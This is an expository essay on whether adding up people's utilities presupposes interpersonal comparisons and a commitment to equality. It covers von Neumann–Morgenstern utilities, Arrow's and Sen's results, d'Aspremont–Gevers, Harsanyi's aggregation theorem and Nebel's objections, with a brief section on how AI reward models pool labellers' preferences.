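# Adding up people's preferences: whether a utilitarian objective presupposes comparisons between persons and a commitment to equality

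## What adding up preferences involves

A utilitarian objective ranks options by adding up how well each one serves every person it affects, usually counting each person equally. It comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of benefits. Economists have used it to argue about taxes, and AI developers use something close to it when they train a system on the pooled judgements of many people. Adding up benefits requires measuring them in numbers, on the same scale for everyone. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether people's preferences can provide such numbers, and whether adding them with equal weights amounts to a belief in equality.

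### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A person prefers one option to another when she finds it more desirable or more worth choosing. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, usually assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means, for example, that someone who likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

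Completeness is open to doubt when the options differ a lot in kind. Perhaps no one can compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Theorists also disagree about what a preference is. Many economists treat it as a pattern in what a person chooses, which makes preferences complete, because a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may have no such judgement.

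A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a higher number means the person prefers that option. Every complete and transitive ordering of a finite set of options has infinitely many utility functions, since any numbers in the right order will do. These numbers are ordinal, meaning that they record only the order of the options. The gaps between them mean nothing, so their averages don't either. For example, if one gamble offers an even chance of two options with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of options with utilities 0 and 5, the first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but lifts the second average to 5, above the first.

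Cardinal information adds the size of one gap relative to another. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard way of getting it in 1944, building on a suggestion that Frank Ramsey made in 1926, and it works by asking people about lotteries. Take a person who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary p until she does not mind which she gets. Say this happens at p = 3/4. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Bangkok must then have the same utility as the lottery:

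u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

If she had been indifferent at p = 1/10, Bangkok would have scored 1/10, meaning that she barely prefers it to Amsterdam. Numbers derived this way from preferences over lotteries are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. The calculation assumes that a person values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this description fits anyone whose preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions.

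The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Start instead with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, and Bangkok comes out at 4, because 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4. The new numbers equal four times the old ones plus one. More generally, if u represents a person's preferences over lotteries, then so does

u′ = a·u + b, for any b and any positive a.

Changing b moves the zero point and changing a changes the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Neither change affects any choice between lotteries, so the two sets of numbers are equally accurate. The ratios between gaps stay the same, so on both scales the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff.

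Suppose a second traveller has the same ranking and the same indifference point. The two travellers' utilities match exactly, but this doesn't show that Cardiff matters as much to one as to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the three cities might range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them, and from bad to quite bad for the other. Rossi (2006) makes the same point in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*. When two people's utilities both run from 0 to 1, their choices are consistent with one of them wanting the favourite option ten times as intensely as the other wants theirs.

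### The weighted sum

Write u_i(x) for the utility of person i under option x, and w_i for that person's weight. The weighted sum is

W(x) = Σ w_i u_i(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + … + w_n u_n(x)

and the objective ranks options by W. Equal weight means the same multiplier for every person, once someone has chosen a common unit. Dividing an equal-weight sum by the number of people gives average utility, which ranks options in the same order as long as the population stays the same.

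An example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which Rossi discusses, illustrates the formula. Adam wants clam chowder for lunch and his sister Eve wants tomato soup. Both children know that Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve only mildly prefers the tomato, and they agree on the chowder. Suppose, using invented figures, that chowder gives Adam a utility of 9 and Eve 4, while tomato soup gives Adam 1 and Eve 6. With equal weights, chowder wins by 13 to 7, and Eve would need more than four times Adam's weight to reverse the result. But multiplying Eve's utilities by ten represents her choices equally well, and tomato soup then wins by 61 to 49. Rescaling a person's utilities has the same effect on the result as changing that person's weight. So "equal weight" has no definite meaning for vNM utilities alone, and a builder needs a normalisation, a rule for rescaling each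 person's utilities so that they can be added.

Adam and Eve settled their dispute by comparing gains. They weighed how much better chowder was than tomato for him against how much better tomato was than chowder for her. They did not compare levels, which would have meant asking which of them was the happier child. Unit comparability is the assumption that one person's gain can be compared in size with another's, so that u_i(x) − u_i(y) can be set against u_j(z) − u_j(w). Level comparability is the assumption that it is meaningful to say one person is better off than another, so that u_i(x) can be set against u_j(y).

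Someone can hold either assumption without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes them by the changes of scale that each permits. Under unit comparability alone, a change must multiply everyone's utilities by the same factor, but it can shift each person's zero point independently. The size of Adam's gain relative to Eve's stays fixed, but statements about who is better off become meaningless. Under level comparability alone, any order-preserving change is allowed if it is the same for everyone, even if it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. It therefore remains true that Adam is better off than Eve, but not necessarily that his gain is larger than hers.

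The two comparisons can also favour different people. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit discusses a case from Thomas Nagel in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit attaches rough figures: in the city the healthy child is at 20 and the other at 10, and in the suburb they are at 25 and 9. The handicapped child is far worse off either way. But the healthy child gains 5 from the suburb while the other loses only 1, so the sum favours the suburb by 34 to 30, because it gives equal weight to each child's benefits, however badly off the child is. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the worse-off child, even if the benefit was smaller, and called a move to the city an egalitarian decision.

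### Three meanings of "egalitarian"

Both defenders and critics describe utilitarian sums as egalitarian, or as the opposite, but they often mean different things by the word, and not always what Nagel means.

One kind of equality is equal weight, which means that each person's utility gets the same multiplier. The philosopher Richard Hare argued that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader view of this kind, on which egalitarians hold that everyone deserves equal moral consideration, while their opponents think that members of a higher caste or a favoured race should count for more. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, classes utilitarian equal weight as a form of impartiality. It requires the calculation to treat people equally but allows them to end up unequally well off.

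Another is the equal-capacity assumption, which treats people as equally able to gain satisfaction. It entered economics through an argument about taxes. In 1920 the British economist A. C. Pigou reasoned that an extra pound is worth less to a person the more they have, so moving money from rich to poor raises total welfare. Lionel Robbins, another British economist, replied that this follows only if rich and poor have the same capacity for satisfaction, which nobody can check by looking into another mind. Robbins still accepted the assumption for practical purposes, but called its justification "more ethical than scientific" in a 1938 article quoted in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*. The assumption concerns the utilities u_i, while equal weight concerns the multipliers w_i, so a planner could give everyone the same weight and still believe that some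 people get far more out of a pound than others.

The word can also mean a preference for equal outcomes. Parfit calls this the Principle of Equality, which holds that inequality in how well off people are is bad in itself. He compares three outcomes. In the first, everyone is at 150. In the second, half the people are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cares only about equality ranks the first outcome best. A utilitarian ranks it worst, since the averages are 150, 199.5 and 150.5. Most people who value both equality and the total would rank the first outcome between the other two. They would accept a tiny inequality if everyone gained 49 or 50, but they would not accept half the population falling to 101 to raise the average by half a point.

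These meanings are easy to confuse because they coincide in one simple case. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, considers dividing a cake among people who each gain less utility from every further slice. To maximise total utility, the divider has to equalise marginal utility, so that one more crumb would add the same amount to anyone's utility. If everybody has the same utility function, this also gives them equal slices and equal total utility, so equal weight and equal capacity together produce equal outcomes. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity". But people differ, so equalising marginal utility doesn't guarantee that they end up equally well off. It can even give more cake to people who already get more utility from each slice.

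Sen has nonetheless argued elsewhere that nearly every moral theory calls for equality of something, and that utilitarians call for equal weights. Temkin agrees that utilitarians are committed to impartiality but denies that this makes them egalitarians in any distinctive sense, since they have no basic concern with how people fare relative to one another. This disagreement is partly about terminology. The substantive questions, which need separate answers, are whether someone who adds up utilities must accept equal weight, assume equal capacity, or prefer equal outcomes.

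### Reward models

The same questions arise in training AI language models. Developers show people, called labellers, pairs of responses to a prompt and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that this procedure treats labellers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. It has worked well on tasks where labellers mostly agree. Where they hold opposed views, such as how blunt to be with a frightened patient, a single score per response cannot match them all. Fitting a single score therefore makes a trade-off between their views, so developers combine many people's preferences into one objective whether or not they intend to.

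### The choices in building a sum

Someone who builds a utilitarian objective, or has to judge an existing one, faces a series of choices. Later ones depend on earlier ones.

1. What to find out about people. A builder might collect only rankings, or vNM utilities, or utilities that also support comparisons of gains or of levels.
2. What reason to give for adding. The best-known is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum from conditions on individual and social preferences.
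3. Whether to treat comparisons between people as facts that evidence can support or as value judgements.
4. Which normalisation to use, since different common units can put different options on top.
5. Which weights to give, and whether equal weight needs an ethical defence or is simply the default.
6. Whether to accept the unequal outcomes that an equal-weight sum may recommend.
7. For a reward model, what the pooled judgements of labellers actually add up to, and whether their choices contain enough information to recover average utility.
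8. Whether to keep the equal-weight sum at all, or to replace it with another rule, such as one that looks first to the worst-off person.

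## What a sum needs to know about people

Ana and Ben have two options. Option P gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben a utility of 1, while option Q gives each of them 5. The equal-weight sum is higher under P, by 11 to 10. A rule that ranks options only by the utility of the worst-off person puts Q first, because that utility is 1 under P and 5 under Q.

Doubling Ben's utilities changes P to (10, 2) and Q to (5, 10). Q now has the larger sum, 15 to 12, and the worst-off rule still selects Q. Adding 6 to Ben's original utilities instead changes P to (10, 7) and Q to (5, 11). P still has the larger sum, 17 to 16, but the worst-off rule now selects P, since the lowest utility is 7 under P and 5 under Q.

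If Ben's numbers are vNM utilities, neither change alters any choice he would make, so his preferences cannot determine which version is right. The sum depends on how Ben's unit compares with Ana's, and the worst-off rule depends on how their levels compare.

### Different numbers, same information

In 1970, Sen turned this kind of test into a general framework, which *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) sets out and criticises. The framework starts from a utility profile, a list with one utility function for each person. A rule takes any profile and ranks the options. Two profiles that differ only in an arbitrary choice of scale carry the same information, so the rule must give the same ranking for both. Economists call this requirement an invariance condition.

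Which profiles carry the same information depends on which comparisons between people are meaningful. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, stated a separate invariance condition for each case. The table lists the main conditions and shows whether each rule's ranking stays the same under every change they permit.

| What the utilities support | Permitted changes | Sum survives? | Worst-off rule survives? |
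|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings, no comparisons between people | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | No | No |
| vNM utilities, no comparisons between people | u_i becomes a_i·u_i + b_i | No | No |
| Comparisons of gains | u_i becomes a·u_i + b_i | Yes | No |
| Comparisons of levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | No | Yes |
| Comparisons of gains and levels | u_i becomes a·u_i + b | Yes | Yes |

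When only levels are comparable, for example, we may take the square root of everyone's utilities. P becomes about (3.2, 1) and Q about (2.2, 2.2), so Q now has the larger sum, about 4.5 to 4.2.

### Why preferences alone are not enough

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied the poorest case, in which a rule has only each person's ranking to work with. In 1951 Arrow proposed four conditions:

- The rule ranks the options for every possible combination of individual rankings.
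- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. The difficulty is easiest to see with two people and a rule that depends only on their utilities, not on what the options are. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that conditions close to Arrow's force a rule to work this way.

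Suppose Ana prefers P to Q, with utilities of 10 and 5, and Ben prefers Q to P, with utilities of 5 and 1. Without comparisons between them, any two numbers in the right order represent each person's preference equally well. The permitted changes to the numbers can therefore turn this conflict into any other in which Ana prefers the first option and Ben the second, so the rule must settle all such conflicts the same way. If it sides with the same person every time, that person is a dictator. The rule also cannot declare every conflict a tie. Writing Ana's utility first, it would then tie both (10, 1) and (11, 2) with (5, 5), and therefore with each other, although Ana and Ben both prefer (11, 2) to (10, 1).

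Sen asked whether vNM utilities would help, since they record the relative sizes of each person's gains. Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof that these utilities do not help. With two options, Ben has only two utilities, and changing the zero and unit can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying by 25 and subtracting 25 turns Ben's 1 and 5 into 0 and 100. Comparing gaps requires a third option, R. Lotteries could show how Ben's gap between Q and P compares with his gap between Q and R, but independence prevents the rule from using R to rank P and Q.

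A builder can avoid the result by giving up independence. Utilities can be added if they are rescaled so that each person's worst option scores 0 and best option scores 1, but adding a third option may then change the ranking of P and Q. Blackorby and Bossert keep independence and conclude that a reasonable rule requires comparisons between people, which leaves open whether such comparisons can be made.

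### What comparisons of gains add

Once gains can be compared between people, a social ranking can use the equal-weight sum of their utilities. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that this sum is the only rule that meets four conditions. The first two are independence and the invariance condition for comparisons of gains. The third is strong Pareto, which requires ranking one option above another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, and requires a tie if the two are equally good for everyone. The fourth is anonymity, which requires the social ranking to stay the same when people swap utilities.

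The main step of the proof shows that two lists of utilities with the same total must tie. For example, P, which is (10, 1), and an invented option, (5, 6), both add up to 11.

1. By anonymity, putting each list in ascending order makes no difference. The lists become (1, 10) and (5, 6).
2. Zero points are arbitrary, so subtracting the same amount from one position in both lists makes no difference either. Take 1 from the first position and 6 from the second. The lists become (0, 4) and (4, 0).
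3. In ascending order both lists are (0, 4), so the two options tie.

P is therefore exactly as good as (5, 6). (5, 6) is better than Q by strong Pareto, because it gives Ben one more and Ana no less. So P is better than Q.

The equal weights in this result come from anonymity, not from the comparability of gains. A rule that counts Ana's utilities twice also gives the same ranking after every permitted change to the utilities, and it meets independence and strong Pareto, so only anonymity excludes it. Equal weight is therefore a requirement of impartiality between people, separate from any fact about how to measure their gains.

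The sum ignores inequality because of the invariance condition itself, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out. Shifting Ben's zero point can put his utility number above or below Ana's, so a rule that ignores such shifts cannot depend on which of them is worse off. The theorem gives no reason to reject Nagel's view that the worse-off child has the more urgent claim, because it assumes that the information behind that view is unavailable.

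Nebel raises a further problem with anonymity. Swapping Ana's and Ben's utilities makes sense only if Ana could be at Ben's level, which requires comparing levels. If only gains are comparable, the argument needs a stronger version of anonymity, on which the ranking of two options depends on the sizes of people's gains and losses but not on who has them. Suppose that Ana gains 5 and Ben loses 5 in moving from one option to another. In moving back, Ana loses 5 and Ben gains 5. These are the same changes with the names swapped, so the options must tie. This version of anonymity therefore already implies that equal gains and losses cancel. Nebel proves that it and strong Pareto yield the sum without any invariance condition, and considers the premise almost equivalent to the conclusion. The theorem is still a good account of what a utilitarian believes, but it has little force against someone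 who doubts that gains and losses should cancel.

### What comparisons of levels add

If levels are comparable but gains are not, the sum is ruled out and rules that favour the worst-off become available. The best known, leximin, ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that leximin is the only rule that meets independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, the invariance condition for levels, and two more conditions, separability and minimal equity. Separability requires the rule to ignore the utility levels of people who are indifferent between all the options. Minimal equity excludes leximax, which reverses leximin by giving priority to the best-off.

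To see why leximin is so extreme, compare P, which gives (10, 1), with an option that gives (6, 5). Ben is worse off than Ana under both, and moving from P to the second option would gain him 4 and lose her 4. But the rule can use only the order of the four numbers, 1 < 5 < 6 < 10. The order is the same in a choice between (1000, 1) and (6, 1.1), where Ben would gain 0.1 and Ana would lose 994, so the rule must favour the same person in both cases. It must therefore always favour the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favour the better-off one, and minimal equity rules out always favouring the better-off.

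Comparing people's utility levels does not by itself lead to concern for the worst-off. Blackorby and Bossert consider replacing separability and minimal equity with continuity, which requires that tiny changes in utilities never cause a jump in the ranking. They also relax strong Pareto to cover only cases where everyone gains. A rule can then rank outcomes by the utility of whoever is in a fixed position, such as the median person or even the best-off.

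The sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so d'Aspremont and Gevers trace the whole disagreement between the sum and leximin to the information each rule uses. This explains the disagreement only when either gains or levels cannot be compared. Someone who can compare both still has to choose between the two rules, and they thought that being able to compare both was the natural case once any comparison is possible.

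In 1978, Deschamps and Gevers studied rules that rank options for at least three people by their utilities alone. Blackorby and Bossert report that anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, minimal equity and the invariance condition for full comparability leave only leximin and rules that follow the sum whenever the totals differ. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, showed that adding continuity leaves only the sum. Leximin violates continuity because a tiny loss to the worst-off person can reverse its ranking. If each pair lists Ana's utility and then Ben's, leximin ranks (5, 100) above (5, 5), but the ranking reverses if Ana's 5 in the first option falls to 4.999, however much Ben stands to gain. Whether this is a defect is disputed, since people who give absolute priority to the worst-off accept such reversals.

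### Whether missing comparisons impose these limits

Maskin notes that even the invariance condition for full comparability can be too strong. Sen had suggested that misery might dominate below some level of utility. A rule that gives extra weight to people below that level would violate the condition, because adding the same constant to everyone's utilities could raise them above that level.

Nebel develops this into an objection to the whole framework, arguing that limits on what is comparable do not by themselves entail the invariance conditions. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness without measuring how much harder one is than another. A collector who keeps only rocks above a certain hardness uses just the ranking. Similarly, a rule can refer to a particular level of well-being, or to a gain of a particular size, without requiring a richer scale.

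One of Nebel's examples is a sum that involves no comparisons between people. It fixes a benchmark gain for each person and adds up everyone's gains and losses as multiples of their own benchmarks. Suppose Ana's and Ben's benchmarks are each 1 on their current scales. P is better than Q for Ana by five benchmarks and worse for Ben by four, so the sum ranks P above Q. Doubling the numbers on Ben's scale makes his benchmark 2 and his loss 8, so his loss is still four benchmarks and the ranking stays the same.

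This shows that adding requires an exchange rate between Ana's and Ben's gains, which the benchmarks supply, but does not strictly require a fact about whether Ana gains more than Ben loses. Halving Ben's benchmark would turn the four into eight and make Q win, and neither person's preferences determine which benchmark to use. A builder who adds utilities without comparing people has therefore decided whose gains prevail, and that decision needs its own justification. Nebel also accepts that, other things being equal, a theory without special levels or benchmarks is preferable because it is simpler.

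### Whether there is a total to maximise

Utilitarians often describe their aim as the greatest total well-being. Nebel (2023) argues in *The Sum of Well-Being* that this requires a richer scale than ranking options by sums does. Suppose Ana gains 5 and Ben loses 4 if we choose P over Q. The net gain of 1 is enough to rank P above Q. If we move the zero of Ben's scale so that all his utilities rise by 6, P's total goes from 11 to 17 and Q's from 10 to 16, but the net gain is still 1. So the net gain represents something real, given a unit, while P's total of 11 depends on where the zeros are.

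Similarly, adding the temperatures of two rooms at 2°C gives 4, which is the sum of their differences from the freezing point of water, not a combined temperature. A meaningful total requires a ratio scale, such as the one for mass or length, on which zero means none of the quantity.

The philosopher John Broome argued that, for a fixed population, the sum of the numbers represents the sum of people's good, because the ranking stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Nebel replies that ranking people by the logarithms of their heights also gives the same order in inches and in metres, yet there is no such thing as the logarithm of a person's height.

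Physicists can add lengths because there is a natural way to combine them. Two rods laid end to end make a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. Nebel looks for a similar operation for well-being and finds a cost in each candidate:

- Joining stretches of life into a longer life implies that their order does not matter, so a life that improves is no better than one that declines. It also implies that enough barely worthwhile time would be better than any wonderful life of finite length.
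- Putting lives side by side in a population, and asking how good the population is, presupposes that its goodness is the sum of the goodness of its lives. Egalitarians deny this.
- Imagining one person living several lives in a row implies that anyone with a good life would do better to repeat it, the more times the better.

A fourth proposal combines the basic facts that make a life good or bad for someone, such as being happy at a certain time. It avoids these problems, but it assumes that one person could have goods matching all those of any number of people, without the goods affecting one another's value. Nebel is undecided about whether a sum of well-being exists.

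The distinction matters little when the same people exist under every option, because net gains settle the ranking. Nebel grants that someone who already knows how to rank outcomes by their utilities has no practical need for a literal total. The distinction matters a great deal when the number of people varies. Suppose a version of P adds a third person, Cal, with a utility of 2. The total rises from 11 to 13. Now subtract 3 from everyone's utilities, which preserves every comparison of gains and levels. The total is 7 − 2 = 5 without Cal and 4 with Cal, who is now at −1. Adding Cal therefore raises the total on the first scale and lowers it on the second, even though the facts are the same.

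Average utility falls on both scales, from 5.5 to about 4.3 and from 2.5 to about 1.3, so averaging needs no natural zero. But if everyone's life is horrible, adding a slightly less horrible life raises the average and so counts as an improvement, which Nebel finds unacceptable. An objective that compares populations of different sizes therefore needs a defensible zero, or some other principle about when adding a person is good.

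### Testing an objective by rescaling

A builder can find out which comparisons an objective relies on by changing one person's utilities and leaving everyone else's alone. If multiplying that person's utilities by a positive number changes the decision, the decision depends on how that person's unit compares with other people's. If adding a constant to the person's original utilities changes the decision, the decision depends on levels.

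It also helps to find the point at which the decision changes. If k multiplies Ben's utilities, the sum favours P as long as

10 + k > 5 + 5k, or k < 1.25.

A builder who thinks Ben's unit could be too small by a third cannot rely on P having the higher sum. Adding more than 4 to Ben's utilities switches the worst-off rule from Q to P.

Some objectives normalise each person's utilities before adding them. Rescaling the raw utilities may then have no effect, because the normalisation undoes it. The comparison between people happens in the normalisation, so the builder should apply the test to the normalised utilities.

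If rescaling each person's utilities separately changes the decision, that is not evidence that the objective is faulty. Arrow's and Sen's results show that any rule that meets their other conditions and never changes its ranking under such rescaling must let one person decide everything. The builder does need a reason for choosing the scale that produced the decision.

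## Harsanyi's derivation of a weighted sum

d'Aspremont and Gevers assumed that gains are comparable between people. Harsanyi had reached a weighted sum two decades earlier, from premises that do not mention comparisons at all. Followers of the economist Vilfredo Pareto had attacked the old idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable satisfactions. Abram Bergson, another economist, had recommended replacing it with a function of any form that suits one's value judgements. Harsanyi's article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) opens with this recommendation, and goes on to prove that the form is much less free once the options include lotteries.

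### Premises and proof

Economists call the result the aggregation theorem. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The social preferences, meaning the ranking of the same lotteries from society's point of view, satisfy these axioms too.
- Strong Pareto holds for lotteries: society prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one, and is indifferent if everyone is.

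The axioms include completeness, transitivity, a continuity condition and independence. Independence requires that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. This axiom is unrelated to Arrow's condition of the same name.

Harsanyi concluded that the social preferences rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities. This does not conflict with Arrow's result, because Arrow asked for a rule that handles every possible combination of preferences, while Harsanyi took one combination as given and allowed the weights to depend on it.

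*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof for two people that uses only fruit and coin tosses. Suppose Ana and Ben both like bananas most and coconuts least, and let each person's utility be 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana. An apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ana, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Ben. Social value is 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. The task is to find x, the social value of giving Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry.

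1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Ana has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Ben an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so by strong Pareto the two tosses are equally good.
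2. The social preferences satisfy expected utility theory, so the value of a toss is the average value of its two results. The first toss is worth half of x. Setting this equal to the value of the second toss and doubling both sides, x is the value of "apple for Ana, coconut for Ben" plus the value of "coconut for Ana, strawberry for Ben".
3. Ana is indifferent between an apple and a 0.6 chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. If Ben gets a coconut in any case, strong Pareto requires society to be indifferent too. So "apple for Ana, coconut for Ben" is worth 0.6·w_A, where w_A is the social value of giving Ana a banana and Ben a coconut.
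4. By the same reasoning, "coconut for Ana, strawberry for Ben" is worth 0.5·w_B, where w_B is the social value of giving Ben a banana and Ana a coconut.

Therefore

x = 0.6·w_A + 0.5·w_B

The weights w_A and w_B come from the social preferences, since the premises do not determine them. Suppose society finds a banana for Ana and a coconut for Ben exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of bananas for both and a 0.3 chance of coconuts for both. Then w_A is 0.7. Applying the formula to bananas for both shows that the weights add up to 1, so w_B is 0.3 and x is 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57. Another society could have weights of 0.999 and 0.001 and still satisfy every premise, so a planner can favour one caste over another without violating Harsanyi's conditions, as long as everyone's weight is positive.

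The proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi used this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992. Other mathematicians have proved the theorem without it, but the algebra is harder and the weights may not be unique.

The comparison of the two coin tosses rules out any concern for equal outcomes. In the first toss, Ana and Ben both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut. In the second, one of them is certain to get a coconut while the other gets something better. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer the first toss, and so to reject strong Pareto for lotteries while keeping it for sure outcomes. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give a powerful AI system, argues instead that the designers should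 leave out a term for equality, because the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition behind such a term. But the two tosses are also evidence about how trustworthy the Pareto condition is, and an egalitarian will count them against it.

### When the weights are positive and unique

*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states how the signs of the weights depend on which Pareto condition is assumed. Harsanyi originally assumed Pareto indifference, which requires only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is. This yields a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative. Strong Pareto, a stronger condition, guarantees that a set of positive weights exists.

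Once each person's scale and the social scale are fixed, the weights are unique if and only if no combination of people's utility functions cancels out to a constant. This fails when one person's utilities can be calculated from other people's. Suppose Cal's utility for every option equals Ana's plus Ben's. Then

u_Ana + u_Ben + u_Cal = 2u_Ana + 2u_Ben = 3u_Ana + 3u_Ben − u_Cal

These three formulas give the same number to every option, although Cal's weights are 1, 0 and −1 respectively. Similarly, if Ana and Ben have identical vNM utilities, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produce the same ranking as weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

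The weights are therefore unique only if preferences are diverse enough that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. This condition can hold for at most two people when there are three options, and for at most ninety-nine when there are a hundred. If a million people rank a hundred options, many different sets of weights produce the same social ranking, and so the same winner, which means no one can work out from the ranking how much each person counted.

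### Weights and units

Even when the weights are unique for given scales, they change with the scales. If someone records Ben's utilities from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, his weight must fall from 0.3 to 0.03 to leave the ranking unchanged, since

w_i·u_i = (w_i/10)·(10u_i)

We can also scale Ana's utilities from 0 to 0.7 and Ben's from 0 to 0.3, which makes both weights equal to 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the theorem this way, as an unweighted sum. The society that counted Ana's banana for more than twice as much as Ben's now appears to give Ana and Ben equal weight.

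Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, otherwise defends Harsanyi but concedes this point. If well-being is comparable between people, the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of it. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a Principle of Impartiality, on which swapping people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Take two levels, L and M. Putting Ana at L and Ben at M must be as good as the reverse, so

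u_Ana(L) + u_Ben(M) = u_Ana(M) + u_Ben(L)

and therefore

u_Ana(M) − u_Ana(L) = u_Ben(M) − u_Ben(L)

A rise from L to M now adds the same amount to the sum, whoever enjoys it. The principle has the same role here as anonymity has for d'Aspremont and Gevers. It is an ethical premise, and it makes sense only if levels can be compared between people.

Sen made the related complaint that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem depend on which utility functions are being added. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers it with a version in which a single rule must handle every combination of vNM utility functions. If the rule also meets Arrow's independence condition, the weights must be the same for all combinations, though different people's weights need not be equal. Mongin points out that classical utilitarianism has always used equal weights, and that deriving them requires a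 separate symmetry condition. Fixed weights also work only if a common unit of utility already exists. If Ben's weight stays at 0.3 when his recorded utilities are rescaled from 0–1 to 0–10, his influence grows tenfold. Any argument for equal weights, including a later one by Edi Karni and John Weymark, must also establish that unit.

### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism. Sen objected that vNM utilities describe choices under risk and need not measure how well off anyone is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with two outcomes. In the first, two people each have 5 units of well-being; in the second, one has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 in both. But suppose each person's vNM utility is the square root of that person's well-being. The utilities then add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome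 and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome ranks higher. Ranking outcomes by this sum resembles prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it.

The square-root utility function also represents aversion to risk. Someone with this function prefers 5 units for sure, with a utility of about 2.2, to an even chance of 10 or nothing, with an expected utility of about 1.6. So if everyone has the same utility function, the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to distribution, which people usually discuss separately. If people are averse to risks to their well-being, the sum of their utilities gives priority to the worse-off, and if they are neutral about those risks, it just adds up well-being.

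Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism therefore needs a further premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis: one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. On this view, an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is just as good as keeping it, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support. The theorem and the Principle of Impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk in well-being is correct for everyone, and if there can be only one, risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetric. This is little help to a builder who starts from people's actual preferences. People differ in the risks they will accept, so either their preferences do not always match what is good for them or one of the premises is false.

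In 1991, Weymark sharpened Sen's objection. The vNM axioms concern only which lotteries a person prefers, and representing those preferences by a utility function whose average ranks the lotteries is a convenience. Someone could instead use the square of each vNM utility, which keeps the options in the same order as long as the utilities are positive. The same social ranking would then be given by a sum of the square roots of these new numbers. Weymark therefore held that the plain sum in Harsanyi's formula has no significance.

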